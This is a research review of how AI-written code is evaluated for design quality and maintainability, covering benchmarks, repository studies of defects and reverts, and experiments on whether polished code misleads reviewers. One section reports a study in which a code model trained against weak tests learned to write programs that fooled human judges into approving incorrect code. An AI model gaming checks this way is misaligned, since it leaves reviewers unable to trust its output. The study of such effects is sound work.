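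Taste-Bench's questions are unusually hard. In every detour, an agent had already chosen the wrong option, so that option must have looked attractive. Removing the questions that all four models could answer from the wording alone made the remaining set harder. The average score was 35.9 percent on engineering detours, compared with 58.1 percent on engineering questions from parallel attempts. Taste-Bench therefore doesn't show how often models choose well in ordinary work, where many decisions are easy.

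### Foresight and the time horizon

Pan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify each question by how far ahead one would need to see before the right choice became clear. Scores fell steeply with this distance:

| When the right choice becomes clear | Questions | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is already visible | 158 | 62.3% | 79.7% |
| The hints already visible are enough | 219 | 42.9% | 57.5% |
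| After the next step | 56 | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| After a check or further work | 69 | 21.0% | 21.7% |

In the last row, the models did slightly worse than random guessing. Strong models usually give the same answer in both orders, so they probably chose the wrong option consistently on most of these questions. That would make sense if they were prone to the same mistakes as the original agents.

The questions cover a short period by the standards of software maintenance. Of the 69 questions in the last row, 56 needed only a quick check, such as running one test. The other 13 required substantial further work, but were too few to report separately. The fall in scores is good evidence that models struggle to predict what will happen a few steps later in a task, but it doesn't directly measure how well they predict what a maintainer will need next year.

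More reasoning did not measurably improve the models' scores. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest changed its score by −0.2 points (95 percent interval −3.2 to +2.8). For the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, the change was +2.2 points (−1.6 to +6.0). Both models wrote the most reasoning on the questions with the longest horizon, where they did worst. One possible explanation is that the deciding information did not exist yet at the fork, so an expert would struggle too. Two human reviewers chose a direction before seeing the outcomes, but the reported 98.8 percent agreement is for the second answers they gave after seeing them. That agreement confirms that the labels match the record, but it does not measure whether anyone could have predicted the outcomes.

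Training improved the performance of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The researchers gave one copy the right answers and had it write out reasoning that led to them. They then trained a second copy, which saw only the questions, to reproduce that reasoning. On engineering tasks absent from its training, the second copy's score rose from 30.0 to 47.9 percent. This is a large gain for a model much smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored nine points higher on the same questions.

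The researchers also had the trained model advise an agent on 41 unseen tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The agent solved 14.6 percent of them without advice, 33.7 percent with the model's advice and 39.0 percent when the advice was always right. Some of this gain may not come from the training, because the advice described decision points from earlier attempts at the same tasks and named two approaches, one of which had worked. Knowing where earlier attempts went wrong could help an agent even if the model giving the advice were untrained. The experiment did not test advice from the untrained model, which would have shown how large this effect was.

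### Task success as the label

Taste-Bench labels answers by whether the task succeeded, which limits what it can show about engineering taste. In one question, an agent must copy login settings into a configuration object in Element Web, a chat application. One option selects the five required fields one by one, and the other assigns the whole block of settings directly. The first is labeled correct because a hidden test checks for exactly those five fields, and the block contains two more. A maintainer might well prefer the first option too, since it keeps irrelevant data out. But if the project later needed a sixth field, the direct assignment would need no edit, and the label doesn't account for this because it reflects only what the test required at the time.

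In another question, the label seems to match good design. An agent working on Ansible, a tool for automating server administration, had to display a placeholder when documentation was missing. It could add the placeholder where the program assembles the documentation for display, or change what some shared helper functions return. It changed the helpers first and broke three existing tests that relied on their output. Changing the helpers forced other code to change, which is coupling in Beck's sense, and here the tests happened to expose it.

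Taste-Bench cannot include coupling that no test exposes, because its engineering questions need either one attempt that passed and one that failed, or an approach that visibly broke. This rule excludes the example Pan and colleagues use to introduce their idea of taste, in which a clean implementation and a hasty one pass the same tests, and the clean one proves better only as later changes become easier. The two `LOG_WARNING()` patches would also be excluded because both pass.

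The same method could measure maintainability if the labels came from later tasks. Researchers could take two working designs from the first checkpoint of a SlopCodeBench problem and have the same agent extend each through the remaining checkpoints several times. The better design would be the one the agent extended successfully more often or at lower cost. Researchers would then test whether a model could pick that design before any of the extensions were made.

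## Defects, rework and refactoring in real repositories

Public repositories record what happens to AI-written code after a project accepts it. Every commit stores its author, its date and the exact lines it changed, so researchers can follow the code for months. But unlike in an experiment, nobody requests the same change to two versions of the same program, so a comparison of AI-written and human-written code also compares the tasks given to AI and to humans. Researchers also have to infer whether an AI or a person wrote a line, which change caused a bug and why somebody edited a file, because the records don't show these reliably.

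### Identifying AI-written code

Some agents commit under their own account names, such as `devin-ai-integration`, and some tools add themselves as co-author in the commit message. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used these traces to collect 302,579 commits by five AI assistants. They checked a sample of 100 by hand and confirmed the attribution of all 99 that were still available.

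That check shows that few of the labels are wrong, but it doesn't show how much AI-written code is unlabelled. A programmer who pastes a function from a chat window appears as its only author, so some of the "human" code in these studies is AI-written. This makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose 30 percent of AI-written files and 20 percent of human-written files need a bug fix. If AI wrote 40 percent of the files counted as human, that group's rate becomes 24 percent, and the measured gap shrinks from ten points to six.

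Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment described. In hand-checked samples, 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files were correctly identified. For comparison, they took human code from before the first AI-labelled commit in each repository. This makes the human label more trustworthy, but it means that the AI and human code come from different periods. The method also finds only code by programmers who credit the tool, and they may be unusually careful.

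### Tracing bugs and counting rework

The standard way to find the origin of a bug is SZZ, an algorithm named after its three inventors' initials. It starts from a commit that fixed a bug and looks up which earlier commit last modified each line that the fix deleted or replaced. It treats those earlier commits as possible origins of the bug.

Suppose a maintainer of the jsonschema project redirects the warnings to a log file and overlooks one stray `std::cerr`. A user complains that half a message is missing, and somebody replaces the stray line. SZZ correctly traces that line to the patch that introduced it. If somebody had reformatted the file in the meantime, the basic version of SZZ would trace the bug to the reformatting instead. If the maintainer spends an hour finding every stray line before making the change, no bug appears and SZZ has nothing to trace, even though the design added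 an hour of work.

SZZ also fails when a fix only adds lines (*LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, 2026). A programmer who adds a missing check for an empty value deletes nothing, so SZZ has no earlier line to look up. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites earlier findings that switching the algorithm that compares two versions of a file changes the output of SZZ for 6 to 13 percent of bug fixes, and that a third of bug reports are misclassified.

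Most field studies of AI-written code count simple events, such as later commits and reverts, or measure churn, which is the share of code that somebody rewrites or deletes soon after it is added. Churn is hard to interpret. Somebody may rewrite a function after a week because it was wrong, because the customer changed the request, or because the author had planned a second draft. Low churn is also ambiguous, because people leave code alone both when it works well and when nobody uses it.

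Refactoring is harder to detect. GitClear, a company that sells tools for analysing code changes, uses moved lines as a sign of it. Harding (2024) defines these as lines cut and pasted into a new file or a new function in the same file. The count includes pointless reshuffling and misses changes that simplify a function without moving its code.

Researchers also sort commits by purpose. Rahman and colleagues compared automatic labels with their own for 618 cases. Keyword rules, such as looking for the word "fix", reached a kappa of 0.38, while three language models reached between 0.69 and 0.72, which is about the level of agreement between two people.

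### Maintenance of files that agents created

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) followed 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people in the same 100 repositories. The repositories came from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents, and each had more than 100 stars on GitHub. The agents were Copilot, Claude, Devin and Cursor. All the files were created before August 2025, and the researchers collected later commits through January 2026, so they could track every file for at least six months.

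In the first month, the AI files received about half as many commits as the human files. Activity on the AI files declined over the next three months, and from the fourth month the gap narrowed until the two groups needed maintenance to a similar extent. The later changes also affected a smaller share of the lines in the AI files. The totals for the whole period show how the work differed:

| Commits after the file was created | 508 AI files | 508 human files |
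|---|---|---|
| All | 1,543 | 1,695 |
| Adding features | 336 | 256 |
| Refactoring | 219 | 256 |
| Fixing bugs | 181 | 284 |
| Made by human developers | 1,284 | 1,576 |

Over the whole period, the AI files had 9 percent fewer commits, a much smaller difference than in the first month. The monthly comparison left out extreme values, but the totals include them. Sawada and colleagues report no significance test, and with only 100 repositories, a few busy projects could account for the gap.

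The most favourable explanation is that the agents wrote better code. The AI files had 36 percent fewer bug fixes, which fits this explanation, but the classifier that sorted the commits has a precision of about 78 percent.

The agents' files may have mattered less. Developers may keep agents away from critical code, and a script that hardly anyone runs will produce few bug reports however badly it is written. Sawada and colleagues did not control for importance or use, so we can't tell from their data whether the code was better or just less important. They could have partly controlled for importance by counting how many other files depend on each one.

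A third possible explanation, that people avoided the files because they found them hard to understand, is unlikely to be the main one. Avoidance should reduce work of every kind, but the AI files received 31 percent more commits that added features and only 14 percent fewer that refactored. It may still play some part, because a developer who wants to avoid a file can make the smallest possible edit, or put the new feature somewhere else, where this study would not detect it.

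The extra feature commits are ambiguous too. Sawada and colleagues suggest that the agents' first versions did not cover all the requirements, so people had to add what was missing. The commits could also come from teams that planned to build in stages.

### Survival, reverts and follow-up commits

Tracking lines instead of files shows a different pattern over time. *Will It Survive?* (2026) compared lines from merged agent and human pull requests in the same repositories. In the first two weeks, developers modified both at about the same rate. By the end of the study, they had modified 28.0 percent of the agents' lines and 34.5 percent of the human lines. This gap opened late, whereas Sawada and colleagues found a gap at the start that later narrowed. Both results can be right, because a commit that adds a function at the bottom of a file counts as maintenance of the file but leaves every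 existing line intact.

The finding also depends on how the lines are counted. The agents' advantage appeared when each pull request had equal weight, but not when each line did, because a few very large pull requests then dominated the result. Rahman and colleagues reanalyzed the same 854,139 lines, varying nine such choices across 88 analyses. For agents that a person supervises, mostly Copilot, the choices changed the size of the advantage but almost never its direction.

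For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the analysis choices. When the researchers treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. This is unrealistic because one commit that renames a variable throughout a project can modify thousands of lines. When they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, only 3 of the 22 analyses still found a difference, no more than they got after shuffling the labels at random. They also applied the designs of five published studies to their own data, and in every case changing a single choice was enough to change the result.

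Reverts, in which a project undoes a change, are a less ambiguous sign of failure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. The revert rate was 11.5 percent for people, 6.1 percent for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5 percent for Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ reliably from the rate for people.

The Codex result has a weak comparison group. It rests on 17,756 pull requests, but only 9,750 pull requests from all the agents combined came from repositories that also supplied human ones. At least 8,000 of the Codex pull requests therefore came from projects with no human pull requests in the comparison, and those projects may have fewer reverts for reasons unrelated to Codex. The revert count is also rough. It includes any commit within 90 days that touched the pull request's most-changed file and had a revert-style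 message, and Kraishan describes no check that the commit undid that pull request.

Kraishan's other main measure, follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, shows how much dividing by size can matter. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. But Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, while the median human one changed 52. Multiplying these medians gives roughly 2.5 follow-up commits per pull request for Claude Code and 2.8 for people, so the apparent tenfold advantage comes mostly from the difference in pull request size.

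Mao and colleagues found that AI code received more follow-up work than human code. The difference was small after 7 days, but over 30 and 90 days the AI commits were edited more often, by more people, and were slightly more likely to need a fix. A minority of commits accounted for most of this. The sampling may have exaggerated the difference, because the researchers took human code only from stable periods, when a project was neither growing nor shrinking much, but did not restrict the AI code in this way. Any commit made in a busy period is likely to be edited more.

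Mao and colleagues compared 36,855 AI-written functions and other small units, and 7,471 whole AI-written files, with human code of similar length from the same repositories. Most structural metrics differed very little. If AI code does need more work later, its complexity scores would have been little help in predicting it.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied whole projects, which avoided the problem of labelling individual lines. The researchers found 806 GitHub projects with a Cursor configuration file and treated the date of the first such file as the date of adoption. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers compared them with 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main language and a similar age and level of recent activity.

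A difference-in-differences design estimates Cursor's effect by taking the change in projects that adopted it and subtracting the change in projects that didn't. If a complexity score rises from 100 to 150 in the projects that adopt Cursor and from 100 to 110 in the others, the estimated effect is 50 − 10 = 40. A before-and-after comparison of the adopters alone would give 50, which includes the effects of everything else that happened in those months. The subtraction works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Cursor. Nobody can observe that, but the researchers found that the groups had followed similar paths before adoption.

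Projects adopted Cursor at different times, so He and colleagues used a version of the method that allows for this. They fitted a model to all the months in which projects weren't using Cursor, used it to predict what each adopting project would have looked like in later months without Cursor, and averaged the differences between the predictions and the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Pattern over time |
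|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (may be chance) | +55% in the first month, +15% in the second, then no clear gain |
| Lines added | +29% | Three to five times as many in the first month, no clear gain after the second |
| SonarQube warnings | +30% | Lasting increase |
| Code complexity | +42% | Lasting increase |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (may be chance) | No clear change |

The complexity figure is a total for the whole project, so it rises when people add code of any quality. In a second analysis, which tracked the growth of each codebase more closely, Cursor raised complexity by about 9 percent and had no effect on warnings. Much of the apparent decline in quality was therefore due to codebase growth. Size was also the main confounder in early research on structural metrics. The 9 percent increase is better evidence that the code itself was more complicated.

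The case that Cursor caused these changes is fairly strong for a field study. The effects on warnings and complexity were larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also made at least 80 percent of the commits. But a team may adopt a new tool because it is about to start a big round of development, which its past activity would not reveal. Many projects in both groups probably used other AI tools, so the results compare Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, not with programming without AI. Agents were also much weaker then than they are today.

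He and colleagues also tested whether complexity slowed the projects. Across all the projects, with and without Cursor, a rise in complexity predicted fewer added lines the next month. This is the closest these studies come to showing that a quality metric predicts later work in real projects. But lines added are a poor measure of effort. A team may add fewer because the code is hard to change, because it has less left to build, or because it found a shorter solution. Complexity would also have had to increase about threefold to cancel the speed gained from Cursor, far more than the 42 percent observed. The researchers suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

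### GitClear's figures on duplication and moved code

GitClear's 2026 report on trends in code changes, written with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev, a trade publication, duplication was 81 percent above its level before AI tools, reuse of existing code was much lower, and AI assisted with a quarter of all commits. GitClear's *AI Research Background* says moved lines fell from 25 percent of changes in 2021 to less than 10 percent in 2025.

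The percentage of changed lines that are moved can fall even when people refactor as much as before. Suppose a team changes 100 lines, of which 25 are moved. If it still moves 25 lines but AI helps it write another 150, the moved share falls from 25 to 10 percent. Beck might still object, because the team now restructures much less for each line it adds.

GitClear compares code from different years, not AI-written code with human-written code. The mix of companies, languages and projects in its data may also have changed over those years. GitClear has a commercial interest in the results because its products measure this kind of problem.

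Other evidence does not clearly support the idea that AI causes the duplication. A study by He and colleagues found no significant increase in duplication after projects adopted Cursor. Mao and colleagues found that 14 percent of lines were duplicated in AI code, compared with 28 percent in the matched human code. However, most of their AI code came from chatbots such as ChatGPT, and agents may behave differently. The ten applications that Kashif and colleagues built with Cursor's agent contained a lot of repetition.

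In GitClear's January 2026 research, heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users, and 9 times as much churn. Their churn per durable line was therefore between 0.9 and 2.25 times that of non-users, which could mean no difference or a substantial one. GitClear says the productivity gap partly reflects which developers use AI most.

### Problems that surface after the commit

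Counts of commits and lines show how often people changed the code, but not what was wrong with it. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) identified 87 types of fault that developers blamed on AI. They used 230 commits whose messages described a fix to AI-written code, 453 exchanges in which a user or ChatGPT pointed out a mistake, and interviews with 20 developers and researchers.

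Commits show faults that got into a repository, while conversations mostly show faults that somebody noticed earlier. The balance between them therefore gives a rough idea of which problems surface late:

| Type of fault | Found in fixing commits | Found in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable algorithm or strategy | 7 | 54 |
| Incomplete feature | 8 | 27 |
| Unhandled special case | 13 | 25 |
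| Invalid fixed value or placeholder | 9 | 5 |
| Incorrect condition | 11 | 4 |
| Weak error handling or missing checks | 12 | 1 |

A wrong algorithm usually gives a visibly wrong answer, so the user complains before committing the code. Weak error handling does no harm until an unusual input arrives, perhaps months later. Error-handling faults also gave the clearest signal in the experiment by Patel and colleagues. They are usually fixed by adding a check, often without deleting any lines. Because SZZ works from deleted lines, it would tend to miss the faults in AI-written code that are most likely to reach a repository.

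The table probably undercounts design problems. Nineteen of the 20 people interviewed mentioned maintainability or readability, and half complained of duplicated code. But the search found only commits whose messages mentioned a fix, a problem, its cause and the name of an AI tool, and someone restructuring a badly organized module is unlikely to write all that. The table also doesn't show how common each fault is, because the counts are small and the conversations had to be public and contain an apology from ChatGPT.

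Liu and colleagues ran static analysis before and after each AI commit, so they could find problems without relying on anyone to report them. They then checked whether the new problems were still in the latest version of the project. About 9 percent of the commits introduced at least one problem. These commits introduced 484,366 problems in total, 89 percent of which were code smells. Of the problems they could track, 22.7 percent remained in the latest version.

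The surviving share was about the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8 percent) as for those less than three months old (21.3 percent). This suggests that developers remove most problems early or not at all, since a steady rate of removal would have left far fewer of the old ones. However, the older commits also came from earlier tools and different projects. In a hand-checked sample, about 85 percent of problems were correctly classified as surviving or not.

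These figures are weak evidence of growing technical debt. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 compared with 432,748), though they added more correctness and security problems than they removed. Liu and colleagues had no human comparison group, because they doubted they could find code that was certainly written without AI. A smell that survives for a year may also be harmless, as the timings by Sjøberg and colleagues suggest.

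### Whether field data can validate a measure of taste

In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to remove one of the main weaknesses of these studies, which is that people and agents are given different tasks. The paper is a registered report, which sets out hypotheses and methods before the research begins, so it contains no results. The researchers will draw on 628,000 issues from 450 established open-source projects and use only fixes from before 2021, when almost no code was AI-written. For each selected issue, they will restore the project to its state before the fix and have agents based on three models write their own fixes. They will then compare the human and agent versions on 110 maintainability metrics and test whether technical debt grows faster across releases in the agents' version of the history.

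Since the issue and the starting code are the same, an agent can't look better because it got an easier job. But the models may have seen the human fixes during training. According to the plan, each agent also starts from the code that people had written up to that point, not from its own earlier fixes. Differences can add up from release to release, but a bad decision in one fix won't make the agent's next fix harder, whereas it could in SlopCodeBench or SWE-Maintain. The outcome is also measured, again, by static analysis scores rather than by the effort that later changes take.

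Field data can't yet validate any measure of taste for AI-written code, because none of these studies compared scores for newly merged AI code with the later work on that code. *Code Red* made a similar comparison for company code, but before coding agents were common. Kraishan counted long lines and nested code in pull requests and followed many of them for 90 days, but used the data to compare agents with people, not to test whether the counts predicted what happened in those 90 days. Sawada and colleagues list a similar test, using complexity, coupling and file size, as future work. The link that He and colleagues found between complexity and later output is a first step, but it applies to whole projects and mixes human and AI code.

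Researchers could run a better test with existing records. They could take merged pull requests of similar size and importance from one project and have maintainers grade them against criteria like those in FrontierCode, without seeing what happened later. They could then count how many places the next few changes to the same code touched and how many fixes followed. The repository would not show how many hours each change took, but a company that logs coding time, as Google does, could add that.

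## Whether polished code misleads reviewers

Maintainers' grades would be a poor guide to later work if they depended more on tidy presentation than on design. This is a practical concern with AI-written code, because models readily produce clear names, full comments and neat layout whether or not the design is good. Surface plausibility is how polished code looks, regardless of whether its logic and design are sound. The hypothesis is that, when the underlying design is the same, a more polished surface makes reviewers more likely to approve code or less likely to examine it closely.

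### When a preference for polish is a mistake

One added comment is enough to polish the worse of the two `LOG_WARNING()` patches:

```cpp
// The message continues on a second line, without repeating the prefix.
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

The comment is accurate, and it makes the direct use of `std::cerr` look deliberate. A reviewer who would have questioned the stray line might now overlook it. But the comment could also draw attention to the one line that matters, so it is not obvious whether it makes reviewers more or less likely to question that line.

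Polish misleads reviewers if they give it more weight than it deserves, or if it hides design faults they would otherwise notice. Higher approval of polished code would not be enough to show either. Clear names and comments make code easier to understand, so a reviewer should prefer the more polished of two otherwise identical patches.

Suppose reviewers approve 80 percent of well-designed patches and 40 percent of badly designed ones when the code is unpolished. If polish raises these rates to 90 and 50 percent, reviewers have become more lenient, but the gap is still 40 points. If polish instead raises only the rate for bad designs, to 60 percent, the gap halves to 20 points. With equal numbers of good and bad designs, overall approval rises from 60 to 70 percent in both cases. Researchers therefore need to know which designs are bad to determine whether polish made reviewers worse at telling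 them from good ones.

### Early experiments on trust in code

Research on this began before language models wrote much code. Psychologist Gene Alarcon and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory proposed that programmers first judge unfamiliar code by quick cues, such as its layout or where it came from, and stop looking once they feel confident enough. In *Application of the heuristic-systematic model to computer code trustworthiness* (2017), Alarcon and colleagues varied the code's readability, organisation and stated source. Professional programmers trusted code more when it was readable and came from a reputable source. The effect of organisation was irregular. An online repeat largely reproduced the results for trust, but not the main effects on reviewing time.

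The same group's code samples come close to separating surface from structure. In *The Influence of Personality on Code Reuse* (2019), Ryan, Walter and colleagues asked 73 programmers whether they would reuse each of 18 Java files. The researchers lowered readability by spoiling only the formatting, such as indentation, braces, capital letters and line length. They lowered organisation by making the control flow confusing, mishandling errors or grouping methods badly. The programmers knew that all the code compiled.

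The paper gives counts for every combination. These are the shares of programmers who would reuse the code at the four extremes, each based on 146 decisions:

| | Bad formatting | Good formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Good organisation | 74% | 84% |
| Bad organisation | 88% | 95% |

Good formatting raised willingness to reuse the code by 10 points when the organisation was good and by 7 when it was bad. Oddly, programmers preferred the badly organised code, and its best-formatted version scored highest. Ryan and colleagues suggest that disorganised code made people look longer and so understand it better. But the 18 files came from different programs, and each seems to have appeared in only one combination, so every cell in the table depends on two particular files. The well-organised files may have been less appealing for some other reason, and differences between files could also explain the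 formatting result.

Evidence on whether comments affect trust in code is mixed. In *The influence of commenting validity, placement, and style*, Alarcon, Gamble and colleagues (2018) changed only the comments in working code and found that bad comments lowered both trust in the code and willingness to reuse it. In *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020) asked 51 programmers about repairs to C programs and found no significant effect of putting comments in the header. The programmers trusted repairs by people more than repairs by GenProg, a program that inserts, deletes and replaces statements until the tests pass. But the repairs themselves differed, so this preference may have been a fair judgment of the code.

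Trusting code is also different from scrutinizing it. In *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort*, Willis, Jessup and colleagues (2024) tracked programmers' eyes and found that they looked more often and for longer at code the researchers had degraded. This is consistent with polish lowering scrutiny, but tidy code also takes less effort to read. The programmers looked most at the errors themselves, such as misused declarations and wrong capital letters, and time spent noticing a wrong capital letter does little to help a reviewer find a bad design.

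Ryan and colleagues describe an older experiment that suggests the opposite. Albayrak and Davenport spoiled the names and indentation in code and asked programmers to find its defects. When both were spoiled, the programmers reported more false defects and missed more real ones. Clear names and indentation can therefore help reviewers find ordinary bugs by making the logic easier to see. They may not help with a design fault that depends on the rest of the project, since they don't show what is outside the patch.

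### Programs trained against a weak check

The programming results of the best-known experiment on misleading AI output don't fit the polish hypothesis, though the experiment is often taken as support for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce output that people rate highly. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they used test results instead. In a pilot, people judging programs had mostly written a few simple tests, about 2.4 per program, so the researchers rewarded the model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

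Ten students then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The training raised their approval rate by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how many programs were correct, and the students' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. On problems the model got wrong both before and after the training, the students accepted the later programs 18.3 percentage points more often.

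The trained model's programs were less readable than before. They misled the students because they passed the tests that the students thought of and avoided common mistakes, so the problem was inadequate testing rather than polished presentation. The lower readability may even have helped to mislead the students, as in the experiment by Albayrak and Davenport. Much stronger models have replaced this one, and the experiment did not examine design. It is still a useful example of optimising against a grade, because the training made human judges less accurate.

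### Repeated code and mild comments

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) is the study most directly about polish and design in agents' work. It covers 3,858 pull requests from the AIDev collection, all to Python repositories with more than 500 stars. It focuses mainly on agents that write a new function when the project already has one that does the job. Ordinary duplicate detectors look for matching text, so they miss a function that repeats another's logic in different words.

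To find such functions, the researchers used CodeSage-Large, a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, or vector, so that functions with similar purposes get similar vectors. They compared every new function in a pull request with every function already in the repository and kept the closest match:

redundancy = the highest cos(v(f), v(g)) over all new functions f and existing functions g

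v(f) is the vector for f, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. If a pull request adds three functions whose closest matches score 0.20, 0.35 and 0.80, its redundancy is 0.80. A separate tool removed functions that the author had only moved or renamed.

This comparison takes a lot of computing, so Huang and colleagues ran it on only one repository, the AI agent framework crewAI, which had 617 pull requests. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In the full dataset, conventional metrics barely differed between the two groups. Among more than 22,000 changed files, only 11 changes reached a cyclomatic complexity of 10 or more, six by people and five by agents.

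The redundancy result agrees with other cases of agents failing to reuse code, such as the second donation system that Opus 5.5 built in sudo L7. It is also compatible with Mao and colleagues' finding that AI code had fewer duplicated lines, if agents tend to rewrite logic where people copy and paste it.

The size of the gap is less certain. Because the score is a maximum, a pull request that adds more functions is more likely to score high. If each new function had a 10 percent chance of closely resembling an old one, a pull request with five new functions would have a 41 percent chance of containing a close match. The averages are also surprisingly low for the best match in a whole repository. Many pull requests may have added no functions, and Huang and colleagues don't say how they scored those. If they scored them as zero, and the rest averaged 0.6 in both groups, the whole gap could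 arise because agents added functions in 48 percent of their pull requests and people in 26 percent. High similarity can also be harmless, since two functions that read different file formats may look alike but both be necessary.

To measure reviewers' reactions, the researchers returned to all 3,858 pull requests. They removed comments by bots, used a language model to score the rest for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutrality, and averaged the scores for each pull request. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' work scored higher than comments on people's work for neutrality, joy and sadness, and lower for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang and colleagues conclude that the surface plausibility of AI code hides redundancy, so technical debt builds up unnoticed.

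Mild comments don't prove that polished code misleads reviewers. A reviewer may see little point in getting angry at a bot, or may write to an agent in short, neutral instructions because that is how people use agents. A reviewer who has caught duplicated code may simply write, "This already exists in `utils`, use that." One who thinks a pull request is hopeless may close it without commenting. The scoring model was also trained on general English, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may score technical discussion incorrectly.

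The study also doesn't test whether the redundant pull requests were the ones that got mild comments. Its redundancy scores come from one repository and its emotion scores from all of them. It doesn't measure polish either. A reviewer normally sees only the changed lines, so a function that repeats one in another file is easy to miss even if it is badly formatted. Not knowing the rest of the project would therefore explain the oversight as well as polish does.

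A better use of the same data would be to check the comments on pull requests that clearly repeat existing code, to see whether a reviewer pointed out the repetition. If reviewers mentioned it less often when the code was more polished, among patches of similar size and from the same kind of author, that would be evidence for masking.

### What practitioners believe

Many programmers believe that reviewers read polished code less attentively. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads about code review. Language models labelled the claims in a random sample of 3,100 recent articles and threads, and the researchers built a causal theory from the labels by hand. The theory has 26 concepts and 67 proposed relationships, several of which concern surface plausibility.

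According to the theory, polished code makes reviewers look less closely, so they catch fewer problems. They also approve it faster, but only because they are paying less attention. One practitioner warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Reviewers who are sceptical of AI code read more closely, catch more problems and take longer. Polish tends to reduce this scepticism, while seeing an AI tool give inconsistent results tends to increase it.

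The net effect could therefore be more careful review or less. A team that has had bad experiences with agents might review a polished agent patch more carefully than a scruffy one from a trusted colleague, while a team without such experiences might only glance at the same polished patch.

Agarwal and colleagues present these relationships as proposals to test, and the sources are weak evidence for them. People who write about code review online include vendors with something to sell and programmers writing out of frustration, and language models may have written some of the posts. The theory also includes other causes of shallow review, mainly the amount of code that agents produce. If a reviewer's queue doubles and most of the new patches are polished AI code, shallow reviews and polish will appear together even if polish has no effect.

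Records of what reviewers do are no clearer. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the agent pull requests merged on GitHub in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, roughly the same as for human pull requests. They cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers of agent code approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real, since a project can start requiring reviews while its reviewers grow less careful. Zhong and colleagues found that AI-written code went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review than human code, which could mean that reviewers paid closer attention or that the code needed more fixing.

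Surveys record what reviewers say they do. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 239 practitioners from 31 countries generally did not say they would reject a pull request just because AI wrote it. They wanted a limited scope, reasons grounded in the project, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. A polished description doesn't guarantee any of these. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software mostly by prompting an AI. About 45 percent of the professional developers said they always check the code before using it, and only people without programming training reported never checking.

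Reviewers' accounts of how they review may not match their behaviour. In an eye-tracking study of pull requests, every participant looked at the author's picture, but only 2 percent said they had.

### Author labels and identical code

That eye-tracking result is from earlier work that Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) review in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*. They also ran one of the few large experiments in this area, varying what reviewers were told about the author while keeping the code the same. In autumn 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four short pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly chose whether to present the author as a junior engineer (Level 1) or a very senior one (Principal), and whether to say in the commit message that the author had used AI.

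The AI label had no detectable effect on any rating. Its estimated effect on the author's perceived competence was −0.03 on a standardised scale, with a 95 percent interval from −0.13 to +0.06. Labelling the author as senior raised ratings of the code by 0.15 and ratings of the author's competence by 0.18. Engineers also rated the same code as more readable and more secure when its author was labelled senior. These effects are small, and neither label changed how many comments the engineers left.

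Earlier experiments had found that reviewers penalized the use of AI. Gai and colleagues reported that engineers at a large Chinese technology company rated AI-assisted authors 9 percent less competent, but the lower ratings came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI tools. Almost 98 percent of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code, which probably explains the difference in results.

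This is mild evidence against the theory's claim about scepticism. If the AI label had made engineers suspicious, they might have left more comments or given lower ratings, and they did neither. But the label described a person using a tool, and reviewers may be warier of an agent that works alone. Some engineers may also have missed the label, since it was just part of the commit message. Butler and colleagues didn't report whether the labels changed how many of the planted bugs people found, which would have been a better measure of scrutiny than the number of comments.

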